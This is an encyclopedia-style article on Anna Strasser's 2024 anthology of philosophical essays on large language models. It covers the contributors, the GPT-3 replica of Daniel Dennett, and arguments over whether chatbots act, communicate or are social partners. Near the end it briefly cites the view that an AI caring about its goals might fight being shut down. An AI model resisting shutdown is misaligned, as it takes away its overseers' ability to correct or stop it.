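# Anna's AI Anthology: Anna Strasser's edited volume on living with smart machines

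## The book, its editor and its reception

*Anna's AI Anthology: How to live with smart machines?* is a collection of philosophical essays about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anna Strasser, a freelance philosopher in Berlin, edited it, and the Berlin publisher xenomoi Verlag published it in 2024. Fifteen philosophers, including Strasser, wrote for it. They discuss whether such machines can act or communicate, whether they are social agents and whether they might become conscious. A 44-page graphic novel by Anna and Moritz Strasser comes with the essays.

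### Editions and contributors

The first edition appeared on 15 May 2024 as volume 9 of MoMo Berlin KonTexte, a series of philosophical writings. Booksellers give its length as 320 or 328 pages. The graphic novel, illustrated by Moritz Strasser, is a removable colour booklet inside the back cover. A paperback and an e-book, both 378 pages long, followed on 12 September 2024. The paperback has the graphic novel in black and white, and the novel's pages account for 44 of the 51 illustrations.

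The book grew out of "Human and Smart Machines as Partners in Thought?", a workshop that Strasser and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel held in May 2023 at the University of California, Riverside, where Schwitzgebel works. The *Call for Papers* from DenkWerkstatt Berlin, which Strasser runs, set a September 2023 deadline for abstracts and offered authors three questions: how we should describe our interactions with AI systems, what capacities we can ascribe to them, and what they will do to society. It listed tool use, "social kinds", conversational partners and an "intermediate category" among the possible answers to the first question. Strasser favours the last of these answers, and she and Schwitzgebel argue in the anthology that some exchanges with language models lie between tool use and full social exchange.

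The call also named nine authors who had already agreed to write. Eight of them, all but Ophelia Deroy, are in the finished book. The other seven of its fifteen authors are Strasser and six people who presumably came in through the open call. The full list follows, with the posts that the authors held around the time of publication.

| Contributor | Affiliation |
|---|---|
| Syed AbuMusab | University of Kansas |
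| Constant Bonard | University of Bern |
| Stephen Butterfill | University of Warwick |
| Daniel Dennett | Tufts University (emeritus) |
| Paula Droege | Pennsylvania State University |
| Keith Frankish | University of Sheffield (honorary) |
| Frederic Gilbert | University of Tasmania |
| Ying-Tung Lin | National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, Taiwan |
| Sven Nyholm | LMU Munich |
| Joshua Rust | Stetson University, Florida |
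| Eric Schwitzgebel | University of California, Riverside |
| Henry Shevlin | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge |
| Anna Strasser | DenkWerkstatt Berlin and LMU Munich |
| Alessio Tacca | UNSW Sydney |
| Michael Wilby | Anglia Ruskin University, Cambridge |

Butterfill's *What Mindreading Reveals about the Mental Lives of Machines* (2024) starts from "mindreading", the psychologists' word for working out what someone else thinks or wants. Bonard's *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* proposes a way to settle that question by experiment. Dennett, the best known of the fifteen, died on 19 April 2024, less than a month before his chapter on language models came out.

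### Language models, agents and the intentional stance

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to continue text. The network is in effect one enormous mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers in it. Given a stretch of text, cut into words and word fragments called tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

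A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, building the answer one token at a time. During training, an algorithm works through a huge body of writing and repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Developers can then fine-tune the network by continuing its training on a smaller set of texts. To turn it into a chatbot, companies train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, often by rewarding the kind of answer that people rate well.

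Such a network gets whatever rules of grammar or facts it has from training, so nobody has to write them in. Philosophers disagree about how to describe the result, and much of the disagreement is about the word "agent".

In philosophy, an agent is roughly a being that does things for reasons, because of what it believes and wants. Someone who pushes a glass off a table because he wants attention and believes the crash will get him some is acting intentionally, while someone who knocks it off by sneezing is not. Many philosophers also require that an agent be able to reflect on its reasons or answer for them, a standard that small children and most animals have trouble meeting, and machines even more so. Software companies use "agent" much more loosely, for a program that carries out a chain of tasks without a person directing each step. A program can be an agent in this sense while it remains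 an open question whether it is one in the philosophical sense.

Dennett's contribution to this problem is the intentional stance, which goes back to a 1971 essay whose main example is a chess computer. A player who wants to predict the computer's next move could in principle work it out from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance. She could also study the program and assume that it runs as its designers intended, which is the design stance. Both are hopeless in the middle of a game. Instead, she assumes that the machine wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose the best move it can find, so she expects to lose her queen if she leaves it undefended. She is taking the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

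Dennett thought there was no deeper fact about whether the computer really wants to win. If the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and over a wide range of cases, then the system has beliefs and desires in the same sense that anything does. Critics answer that this confuses a handy way of talking with a truth about the machine, which behaves as if it wanted to win but wants nothing. It is also easier to assign a goal to a chess computer, because the rules of the game fix it, than to a chatbot. A chatbot's goal might be to continue the text plausibly, to please the user or to tell the truth, and each of these leads to different predictions about what it will write.

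### Anna Strasser

Strasser had been publishing on machine agency for nearly two decades when the anthology appeared. Her book *Kognition künstlicher Systeme* ("The Cognition of Artificial Systems") came out in 2006. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the book argues that philosophers have built their concept of action around human beings, and that this has kept them from granting that an artificial system could act. Strasser kept that concept and added a lower-level one, the "quasi-action" (*Quasi-Handlung*), to distinguish categories of machine behaviour.

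Most of her later work follows the same pattern. A 2012 paper deals with self-consciousness in infants, and a 2018 paper with whether animals can read minds. In both cases the standard definitions describe a sophisticated adult, and Strasser looks for a less demanding notion that still separates the interesting cases from the trivial ones. In 2015 she argued that a system can qualify as an active participant in a collective action without qualifying as an intentional agent by itself. This argument extends easily to chatbots. It is unclear, though, whether a new intermediate category explains anything or only names the puzzle, and the value of her proposals depends on how precisely she can define it.

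By her own account, Strasser held research posts in Freiburg from 2004 to 2007 and at the Berlin School of Mind and Brain from 2009 to 2016, and spent part of 2018 as a visiting fellow with Dennett at Tufts. She then founded DenkWerkstatt Berlin (roughly "Thinking Workshop Berlin"), which organises philosophical talks and workshops. Since autumn 2020 she has also been an associate researcher at LMU Munich. According to the seminar series PhilTech Talks, she was a fellow with Schwitzgebel at Riverside from March to June 2023, when the two held their workshop. She has also presented a chapter in the series from a forthcoming book, *Inbetweenism*, whose subtitle describes existing ethical positions as "outdated when facing generative AI technology".

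The anthology was Strasser's second collection on AI with xenomoi. The first, *Künstliche Intelligenz – Die große Verheißung* ("Artificial Intelligence: The Great Promise"), appeared in 2021 as volume 8 of the same series, with Wolfgang Sohst, Ralf Stapelfeldt and Katja Stepec as co-editors. Tufts University's *Publications* page for Dennett lists his essay in it, which Strasser and Stapelfeldt translated into German. The essay discusses what Dennett called Turing's "strange inversion of reasoning". Darwin had shown that a process with no understanding can produce beautifully designed organisms, and Turing showed that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett concluded that competence can come before comprehension and that comprehension can be built from it.

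### The Dennett model

Before the anthology, Strasser had helped to build a language model of Dennett, one of its authors, with his cooperation. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) described the plan in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?* They wanted to find out how to build the best model and to explore the limits and risks of such replicas.

In a second paper, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on Dennett's writings. They put the same ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, collecting four answers per question from the model without picking out the good ones. For each question, participants saw Dennett's answer alongside the model's four and had to say which was his, so blind guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

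| Group | Participants | Success in finding Dennett's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | similar to the experts |
| Ordinary research participants | 98 | near chance (20%) |

The experts chose the right answer 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose at least one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. If an expert either recognises the right answer or guesses blindly among the five, a score of 51% means recognising it in about 39% of cases (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.20 ≈ 0.51), and a score of 80% would have meant recognising it in 75%. This calculation is rough, because real experts can usually rule out an answer or two, but the shortfall is large however the scores are interpreted.

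The press reported the result before the paper was formally published. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* listed some of the questions, including whether human beings have free will and whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain. The article also explained that the experiment was not a Turing test. In a Turing test the judge can question the machine and follow up on weak replies, whereas these participants read short, finished answers, which are much easier for a model to make convincing than an hour of conversation.

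Later writers have tended to overstate the finding slightly. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) counts it among the "most shocking" demonstrations of what LLMs can do, and at one point calls the machine's answers ChatGPT output, though the model was GPT-3. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of LLMs in research, cites it for the view that such models can write texts comparable to those of professional philosophers. But the participants were asked to pick out Dennett's answer, not to grade the answers as philosophy, and the experts still picked it two and a half times as often as they would have by chance. The scores show that a model could imitate a living philosopher well enough to mislead people who knew his work, at least in short passages, but they don't show whether the model understood any of it.

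GPT-3 dates from 2020 and OpenAI has replaced it many times since, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. Strasser was still writing about the topic in 2025. "I can't stop thinking about digital replicas", Strasser wrote when announcing a paper with Jurgis Karpus on how far slivers of a person might live on in such a copy.

### Reception

Strasser announced the anthology's release on 20 May 2024, and in August it was on display at the book fair of the World Congress of Philosophy in Rome. The launch took place on 7 October 2024, in person and online. Strasser promised "REAL HUMANS discussing Keith's paper", meaning Frankish's chapter. Two weeks earlier, she and two of the book's contributors, Schwitzgebel and Nyholm, were on the programme of an online workshop on social cognition and agency that AbuMusab organised at the University of Kansas.

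No review of the whole volume seems to have appeared in a philosophy journal. Writers have instead cited and replied to single chapters, as is common with edited collections. The authors made this easier by putting chapters online. Bonard (2024), for example, posted a first version in February, three months before the book went on sale. Readers who find a chapter online may never see the other essays in the book.

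A later publication, the July 2025 special issue of *Philosophy & Digitality* titled "LLMs and the Patterns of Human Language Use", sometimes comes up in connection with the anthology. Christoph Durt and Sybille Krämer edited the issue, not Strasser, though the journal's table of contents lists her as the author of one article. Most of the papers go back to a workshop in Berlin in August 2024. Strasser's DenkWerkstatt had circulated the call for the workshop, and she belongs to the group within the German Society for Philosophy from which it emerged.

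The issue also starts from a firmer position than the anthology. Durt and Krämer write in their *Introduction* that most of their contributors see no need to ascribe mental capacities to machines to explain how they produce meaningful text. Much of the argument in the anthology is about whether to ascribe such capacities. Strasser's article in the special issue, "Why a careless use of AI tools may contribute to an epistemological crisis", mostly avoids that dispute and deals with education and trust. If readers can no longer tell human from machine writing, as many could not with Dennett, it becomes hard to say who the author of a text is. She adds that the tools are unreliable, and that people who lean on them may lose the skills they need to notice the errors.

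## Do language models act and communicate?

A chatbot that answers a question might be acting for a reason, as a person would, or it might only be producing text that looks like an answer. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) argues that it does act for a reason, but that the reason is never to tell anybody anything. Bonard thinks it is too early to say whether chatbots communicate, and proposes experiments to find out. Dennett refused to rule out that machines could understand, but wanted heavy penalties for anyone who passes them off as people. Frankish refers readers to Rust's chapter, "Minimal agency in living and artificial systems", for a detailed examination of the different notions of action and how they apply to LLMs.

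### Deep and shallow theories of belief

Someone who answers a stranger's question usually wants to help and believes the answer is correct. Frankish asks whether LLMs have beliefs and desires in order to find out whether they act for reasons in this way. The answer depends on what beliefs and desires are.

He sorts the theories into two groups. A deep theory treats a belief as a state inside the brain or processor that represents some fact and that the system can use when it reasons. A shallow theory treats a belief more like a character trait. Conscientious people are those who behave conscientiously in all sorts of situations. Likewise, on a shallow theory, people who believe it will rain are those who behave in ways that would make sense if it were going to rain. What makes sense also depends on whether they have washing on the line and mind getting wet. Something in their heads must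 produce this behaviour, but a shallow theory doesn't specify what. Dennett's intentional stance is a shallow theory.

Frankish adopts a shallow theory partly because people ascribe beliefs to one another every day without assuming anything about brains. He also wants to give LLMs the benefit of the doubt, and a machine can satisfy a shallow theory whatever its internal workings. Like Dennett, he ascribes only the beliefs and desires needed to predict behavior. It can be useful to treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something steady, but the thermostat has no beliefs about rooms or temperatures because it can't tell them from anything else.

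To test ChatGPT 3.5 by this standard, he asked it whether Honoré de Balzac ever married, where, whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and where the bride was. He also asked where Sally, whose favourite author is Balzac, should go if she wants to visit the town where her favourite author got married. All the answers were consistent with a wedding in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married there. As with the chess computer, the physical and design stances don't help predict particular answers. He concludes that LLMs have millions of beliefs.

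This argument is a little quick, because someone who knows where Balzac married and that the model usually gets such facts right could predict every one of those answers without mentioning the model's beliefs. A mistake would make a better test. In another trial, ChatGPT put the wedding in Paris. If it had then sent Sally to Paris and placed the bride there too, the obvious way to predict those answers would have been to ascribe the false belief to the model. If it had sent her to Berdychiv, there would have been no settled belief to ascribe. Frankish doesn't report what came next, and he admits that LLMs sometimes contradict themselves in ways that defeat this kind of interpretation.

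### The chat game

Beliefs lead to action only when combined with desires, so an LLM that acts must want something. Frankish uses J. L. Austin's division of the things people do with words to work out what it wants. Saying "Your hat is on fire" is a locutionary act, the act of saying something meaningful. In saying it, the speaker also informs the hearer about the hat (an illocutionary act) and may thereby alarm them (a perlocutionary act). People normally say things to inform, warn or persuade somebody.

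Frankish sees no ground for thinking that LLMs want to communicate. Someone who takes the intentional stance credits a system with the desires it ought to have, given its needs. A dehydrated animal, for example, ought to want water. People ought to want to communicate, because they are social creatures who can't meet their needs without cooperation. An LLM doesn't maintain or reproduce itself and gains nothing by informing anybody, so it seems to have no reason to say anything.

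Frankish's solution is to compare LLMs to a chess computer. The simplest explanation of why the computer plays is that it wants to play chess, since it doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time. LLMs, he proposes, want to play the "chat game", in which a single player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply in a way that people would count as cooperative. The standard comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose four maxims are to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Users can change the rules for a session by asking for fiction, which suspends truthfulness, or for verse. On this account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play the chat game and believed that this was a good move, and LLMs never assert, advise, warn or apologise. Frankish calls them "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs and almost no wants.

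If we could observe only people's conversation, it would fit the chat game too. Frankish attributes more desires to people because they also do many other things, which a desire to chat could not explain on its own. He also considers the simpler suggestion that an LLM wants to predict the next word. To predict the model's output that way, we would have to attribute to it detailed beliefs about which words follow which, and that would be no easier than working from its design.

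Frankish's argument from needs is the weak point in his case. A chess computer has no needs either, yet he attributes a desire to it based on what its makers built it to do. Companies train chatbots to be helpful, so by the same reasoning a chatbot might want to help. Frankish treats this training as practice at the chat game and would reject a desire to help because it adds nothing to the predictions. His case therefore depends on preferring the simpler explanation, and it holds only as long as the chat game predicts everything an LLM does.

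The Balzac question comes from Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, in which a character reads in a newspaper that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. Dennett never forgot the sentence and would have bet on it in a quiz, though without much conviction. He called this attitude to a sentence an "opinion", and Frankish thinks that LLMs' beliefs are similar. But people also reason from the sentences they accept. Someone who accepts that they should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a brand of crackers contains it, won't eat the crackers. Frankish pictures such reasoning as the penthouse of a tower. The lower floors are older abilities, many of them shared with other animals, that people use to decide which premises to accept and what to do about the conclusions. In his view, LLMs have the penthouse without the lower floors, and when they seem to reason they are mimicking the reasoning in their training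 data.

He infers three risks. Users may mistake the game for real cooperation and trust the machine too readily, and other people may exploit that trust. Language loses some of its value when machines with no needs produce it. And if new models learn from text that older models wrote, the language may drift in ways that serve no human purpose. The risk of misplaced trust depends heavily on his analysis, since a machine that really wanted to help would deserve more trust, but the risk of drift hardly depends on it.

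### Bonard's test for communication

Bonard begins with ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s and that in one version played a psychotherapist. A keyword such as "mother" triggered a stock reply like "Tell me more about your family". It also turned users' sentences around, swapping "my" for "your", and when it found no keyword it went back to something they had said earlier. Playing a therapist helped, because a therapist who says "Tell me more about boats" doesn't seem ignorant of boats. Although Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Yet ELIZA's 200 lines of code show that it understood nothing she wrote.

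On the theory that Bonard takes from Grice, ELIZA lacked the capacity for ostensive communication, in which a speaker openly shows an intention to communicate and the hearer recognises it. Ludo might secretly leave Merel's handkerchief at a murder scene to make the detective suspect her. Even if this works, he hasn't told the detective anything. But if he looks the detective in the eye and theatrically throws down what they both know is Merel's handkerchief, he has accused her as clearly as if he had spoken. Open intentions also let people communicate more than the literal meaning of their words. When Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party and Pauline answers "He forgot his wallet", Adrien understands that there is no beer because he expects her answer to be relevant.

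ChatGPT 3.5 got that example right when Bonard tried it. It may have understood Pauline or it may have had better tricks than ELIZA, and nobody can check by reading the neural network as Weizenbaum could read his code. Some philosophers have tried to settle the question by considering how the network is designed. David Chalmers remarked in 2020 that GPT-3 seemed to have no goals beyond completing text, which would mean it had no intention to communicate. Bonard replies that a network might acquire other goals as a means to completing text, since working out what a writer intended could be the easiest way to guess what comes next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, make a similar point against what they call the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that LLMs only predict tokens from the fact that their initial training rewarded them for doing so. This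 shows that LLMs could have communicative intentions, but it is no evidence that they do.

Bonard proposes using behaviour to test whether an AI can communicate. The first step is to list the mental capacities that communication requires, according to the best theory of human communication. The second is to find or design experiments that reveal those capacities, and the third is to run them on the AI. If the AI does as well as people do, that is evidence that it can communicate. The list must be complete, because a machine could have every capacity on a partial list and still lack something essential. The strong version of the proposal therefore requires a theory that names both necessary and sufficient capacities.

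Confidence in the result depends on confidence in both the theory and the tests. Someone who is 80% sure of the theory, and 70% sure that the tests reveal the capacities it lists, could be about 56% sure (0.8 × 0.7) of the result from a pass alone. The method also presupposes functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or an intention because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of.

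Bonard reviews experiments that researchers had already run on AI systems by the end of 2023:

| What the experiment tests | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing beliefs to others | Sally's candy moves from a box to a basket while she is out. Where will she look for it? | Most researchers found AI systems poor at such tasks, but a few found GPT-4 human-like |
| Understanding what a speaker implies | Exchanges like the one about Joe's wallet | Hard for LLMs, though GPT-4 did much better than its rivals |
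| Decisions and causal reasoning | Classic experiments from cognitive psychology | GPT-3 beat people on some tasks and failed badly at causal reasoning |
| Grasp of word meanings | Comparison of brain scans of readers with the numbers by which LLMs represent words | "Remarkable structural similarity" |

The scores are out of date. Millière and Buckner report that LLMs now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests and that the leading models match or exceed people on many benchmarks. Bonard's method remains much more relevant than the results, as do the difficulties he admits. One is shortcut learning. An image classifier may seem to recognise cows until someone shows it a cow that isn't standing on grass. The language model BERT did well on a standard test of understanding by picking up on telltale keywords, then did badly when researchers changed the wording slightly. Millière and Buckner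 still find that superficial changes to a task can make performance collapse. Test questions may also appear in the training data, which is a particular danger for Bonard's plan because the classic psychology experiments are widely available online. His other two worries are that behaviour may not reveal mental capacities at all, and that communication may require consciousness, which behavioural tests may be unable to detect.

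### Dennett and counterfeit people

Dennett's chapter is on cherry-picking, which in AI usually means showing only a model's best outputs. Tufts University lists a June 2023 draft called "We are all cherry-pickers", presumably an early version. He also gave a talk on the concept in March 2024. According to the summary by Schmidt (2024), in *Dr. Daniel Dennett*, he first resisted the claim that systems such as ChatGPT will never reach "real understanding", and then argued that "we shouldn't try to make counterfeit people". He thought the penalties for doing so should be prohibitively high.

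Dennett had made the case for this in *The Atlantic* in May 2023. He argued that people treat anything that talks sensibly as a person, that even experts can hardly avoid doing so, and that companies that build convincing imitations therefore put everyone at risk of manipulation. In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) notes how scathing Dennett was about the "AI community", although many of its members were fans of his.

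The warning is consistent with his generous standard for belief. A chatbot can have real beliefs by that standard and still be a fake person, since even a chess computer meets the standard and nobody mistakes a chess computer for a person. The danger he described is also the first of Frankish's risks, and it doesn't depend on which theory of belief is right.

### Is the right behaviour enough?

The disagreement between Bonard and Frankish goes beyond chatbots. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a robot that looks up every reply in an enormous table, which scientists have filled with whatever a person called Val would say. Talking to it is just like talking to Val, so on a shallow theory it seems to have Val's beliefs. Bonard agrees with Block that the robot isn't intelligent, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Bonard treats good answers as evidence of the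 right process inside, whereas Dennett and Frankish think having a belief is nothing more than showing a rich enough pattern of behaviour.

Nobody could build the robot, because even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, a hundred-word conversation could go in 10^100 ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Anything that really converses like Val must therefore work out its replies somehow, and a shallow theorist can say that this is why behaviour is such a good guide. LLMs aren't lookup tables either. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they produce text found nowhere in their training data and that they can memorise only a limited amount. This evidence doesn't settle whether they work out their replies by anything like understanding.

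Researchers can now check some of this by looking inside the models. An LLM given "The keys to the cabinet" should predict "are" next, although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which a model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects after researchers erased the information about singular and plural from its internal states, which shows that it had been using that information. Bonard set aside the analysis of algorithms because neural networks are black boxes, but allowed that scientists might one day open them, which they have begun to do for grammar.

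This also challenges Frankish's assumption that a shallow theory is the most favorable to LLMs. If researchers found a state inside a network that represented what the user wanted to know and drove the reply, a deep theorist could credit the network with a wish to inform, even if we could predict the same words by assuming it was only playing the chat game. Evidence that a network tracks subject-verb agreement falls far short of this, though.

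A blunter objection is that an LLM's output is meaningless because the network has only dealt with the forms of words. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in 2021 that people need a large body of knowledge, for example about objects and processes, before they can learn a language, and that the type of network behind ChatGPT starts with none. Bonard answers that it might acquire this knowledge during training. A simpler reply is that "Balzac married in Berdychiv" has a meaning in English whatever produces it, and a reader can learn something from it. The dispute is about whether the LLM means anything by the sentence, which would require an intention. Cooperation in Grice's sense also requires a purpose, one that the speakers share. Text can satisfy all four of his maxims without anybody cooperating, which is how Frankish's chat game can have just one player.

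### From chatbots to agents

Software companies call an LLM an agent when a program carries out the commands the LLM writes and returns the results to it as text. The agent can read the files of a faulty program, change some code, run the tests and try something else if they fail. By late 2026, agents can keep working this way through long tasks. Chai and Railton (2026) say in *Agency in Humans and AI* that AI development increasingly draws on this capacity to act on the world and with other agents.

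Frankish stated that the chat game leaves action out. It has no moves such as fetching things, and nothing leads into it from perception or out of it to behaviour. An agent has both connections. A brain only sends signals to muscles and glands, and nobody concludes that people merely play a signalling game. So the fact that the agent's network produces only text doesn't show that its commands are just further moves in the chat game, as a defender of Frankish's view might argue. By Frankish's own standard, we should ascribe the desires we need to predict the behaviour. To predict what the agent will do after a failed test, it helps a great deal to assume that it wants the test to pass, and very little to assume that it wants to chat.

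He could reply that the agent wants this only as a means. He already allows LLMs "instrumental desires" that serve the desire to play, and the game might now be to do whatever the user asks. But that comes close to wanting to help, which he denied. His claim that LLMs have no use for communication is harder to defend. An agent that needs a password to finish a job has to ask somebody for it, which looks a lot like asking a question because one needs the answer. We would need tests like Bonard's to decide whether this is ostensive communication.

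The image of the empty tower has also dated. Frankish wrote that LLMs shuffle sentences around "without putting the results to any further use", but an agent that reasons its way to a diagnosis then acts on it and finds out whether it was right. Strasser pointed out to him that LLMs might count as trial-and-error learners during training, which would put them on one of the lower floors, and that they return to "frozen intelligence" in use. Training by trial and error has since become a standard way to improve a model's reasoning. Agents can also keep notes between sessions, although this doesn't change the network itself.

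None of this gives an agent needs. It is no worse off if the tests fail, and it would take on the opposite task just as readily. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI has genuine agency, partly because it works within "pre-programmed objectives". The phrase fits a thermostat better than an LLM agent, whose user states the goal in a sentence and leaves it to find the steps, though the goal still comes from someone else.

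How much the change matters depends on the notion of agency, the subject of Rust's chapter. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats agency as a profile with several dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. An LLM that gains tools clearly moves up on effects and planning, but whether it acts for reasons is still disputed. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* rejects the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system. That is a fair caution here, because the same network is a chatbot or an agent depending on the software around it and what people let it do.

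Frankish ends by advising anyone who wants to build a machine with general intelligence to start with social robots that have needs of their own, because people could then manage the machines by appealing to their interests. LLMs have "no skin in the game", so he expects governing them to take heavy-handed control of the people who build and use them. *Desire homuncularism*, a paper on what it takes for a system to really care about anything, gives a reason to hesitate, because a system that cares about its goals is more likely to fight for them, and an indifferent one seems easier to shut down safely. If so, the lack of desires that Frankish finds frightening in LLMs also helps keep them manageable.

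## Are language models social partners?

A chatbot may act in some minimal sense without anybody acting *with* it. According to the tool view, machines cannot act, so nobody can act with them, and a person who chats with one is only using a tool. The best support for this view comes from theories of joint action, which try to explain how two people painting a house together differ from two strangers who happen to be painting the same house.

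### What joint action is supposed to require

Michael Bratman's theory of joint action is the best known. Roughly, two people act jointly when each intends that they do the thing together, their plans fit together, each responds to what the other does, and all this is common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. To have such intentions and knowledge, people need to understand what intentions and beliefs are and have some skill at working out what others have in mind.

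Both partners must also intend the shared goal. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, imagine two cooks making hollandaise sauce, one of whom helps only because a crazed Gordon Ramsay is pointing a gun at them. The sauce gets made, but the cooks aren't really collaborating. A chatbot seems even less like a collaborator than the frightened cook, who at least wants something.

The problem with these conditions is that they also exclude small children. In an example from *Joint action without robust theory of mind* (2021), a child and her parent build a simple tower together, although the child can't yet reason about what her parent thinks she believes. Developmental psychologists hold that children learn about other minds partly through activities like this, which they could hardly do if they had to understand minds before joining in. Elisabeth Pacherie made a similar objection to Bratman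 in 2013, which the lecture slides *Pacherie’s Objection to Bratman on Shared Intention* quote. Bratman can partly accept it, because he offered his conditions as sufficient for acting together and left open that something else might also be enough. But then a chatbot that doesn't meet them might still be more than a tool.

Strasser and Wilby also reject two more general arguments for the tool view. Donald Davidson held that beliefs and desires come only in large, coherent sets. For example, he thought nobody can intend to pour a cup of coffee without believing that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and much else. Strasser and Wilby reply that this would require a sudden jump from having no intentions to having the full set, both in evolution and in every childhood, whereas the change seems to be gradual. John Searle held that mental states are biological, like digestion or secreting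 bile. Strasser and Wilby reply that living bodies may be just one way of realising agency.

Strasser and Wilby conclude that we should assume by default that some machines can take part in joint action. That is too strong, since refuting two arguments against machine partners doesn't provide an argument for them. They also mention a difference between infants and machines but give it little weight. People doubt that infants are full social agents because infants have trouble recognising minds in others, whereas they doubt that machines are because machines may have no minds of their own. The evidence about children counts only against the doubt about infants.

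### Quasi-sociality

In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) ask how far someone chatting with a language model is acting jointly with a collaborator. They think some interactions with current or future AI may be neither mere tool use nor properly social, and they call these quasi-social. In such an interaction, the human draws on social skills and treats the machine socially, which isn't entirely fictional or pointless, and the machine has features that make this treatment "more than just metaphorically apt". Strasser (2024) repeats this definition in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, a talk in Göttingen.

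Suppose a tenant is using a chatbot to draft a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. She mentions, as she might to a person, that the landlord is touchy and that she is nervous about annoying him, and the chatbot makes the next draft gentler. Someone who begs a car to start is also treating a machine socially, but the begging has no effect on the car. A child's confidences to a teddy bear are equally one-sided. In *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, AbuMusab reports that Strasser and Schwitzgebel describe such one-sided social behaviour as "thrown into the void".

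In an earlier paper on responsibility, Strasser counted artificial agents as social interaction partners if they use socio-cognitive abilities to contribute to a "reciprocal exchange of social information". The chatbot that softens the letter seems to meet this condition, at least if responding appropriately to a social cue is enough to show a socio-cognitive ability.

Strasser places this position between two mistakes. People who focus on how much an LLM differs from a brain may overlook social abilities that it realises in a different way. Others read too much into how human its conversation sounds, as Blake Lemoine did in 2022 when he claimed that Google's chatbot LaMDA was conscious.

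She also argues that encounters with artificial systems must have something in common with human ones, because otherwise researchers couldn't use avatars and other such systems to study how people interact. But this shows only that people react to both in similar ways. Researchers can likewise study pilots in a flight simulator even though it doesn't fly.

People also don't always react to machines as they do to humans. AbuMusab discusses a 2019 experiment by Ouriel Grynszpan and colleagues in which two people sat on either side of a curtain, each turning a knob and feeling the other's movements through it. Sometimes a robot took over one of the knobs without the participants' knowledge. The researchers looked for intentional binding, a tendency to experience one's action and its effect as closer together in time than they are, which psychologists use as an indirect measure of the sense of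 agency. They found it only with human partners. AbuMusab answers that we can learn little about conversation from knob-turning, and predicts, perhaps correctly, that the result might be different with a chatbot that started conversations and replied at a human pace.

Strasser and Schwitzgebel discuss the possibility that *future* LLMs might be "junior participants" in asymmetric joint actions, in which the participants have very unequal abilities.

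### Strasser's conditions

In *From tools to social agents* (2020), Strasser looked for the minimal conditions a junior participant would have to meet, some for agency and some for coordination. In the Göttingen talk, coordination includes anticipating the other's next move, having a minimal sense of commitment and exchanging social information. A father building a tower of blocks with his two-year-old is a good comparison for the tenant and her chatbot.

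To have **minimal agency**, the junior participant must act, but it doesn't need the whole network of beliefs that Davidson requires. It needs states that represent something and guide its actions, but it needn't be alive or conscious. The child who puts a block on top and steadies it when it wobbles easily qualifies. The chatbot arguably qualifies too, if it moves the request for repairs to the first line after learning that the landlord only skims his mail.

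But the two cases differ over the goal. The child may want a taller tower or decide it would be more fun to knock it down, whereas the tenant's chatbot has no view on whether she should write to her landlord at all. Strasser and Wilby accept this and describe machines as potentially expert in means but "completely silent" about ends. So if joint action requires both sides to intend the end, the child can meet the requirement but the chatbot can't. Strasser has to relax the requirement to include machines, and the example of children doesn't help her justify that.

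**Minimal mindreading.** Coordinating with a partner requires anticipating what they will do. Strasser borrows a theory from Butterfill, who developed it with the psychologist Ian Apperly and whose chapter in the anthology also deals with mindreading. According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*, the two explored how a being with few concepts could track what others see, know and believe without representing these states as such. The child may follow her father's eyes to the red block and expect him to pick it up without knowing what a belief is.

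Strasser stresses that these processes are implicit, automatic and nonverbal, so the theory doesn't fit language models well. It describes creatures that can follow a glance but can't explain what anybody thinks. A chatbot working from text can't follow a glance, but it can write fluently about what the landlord probably believes. It may well anticipate the tenant's next request, but if it does, it uses a different process, and we can't judge how reliable that process is from the infant research.

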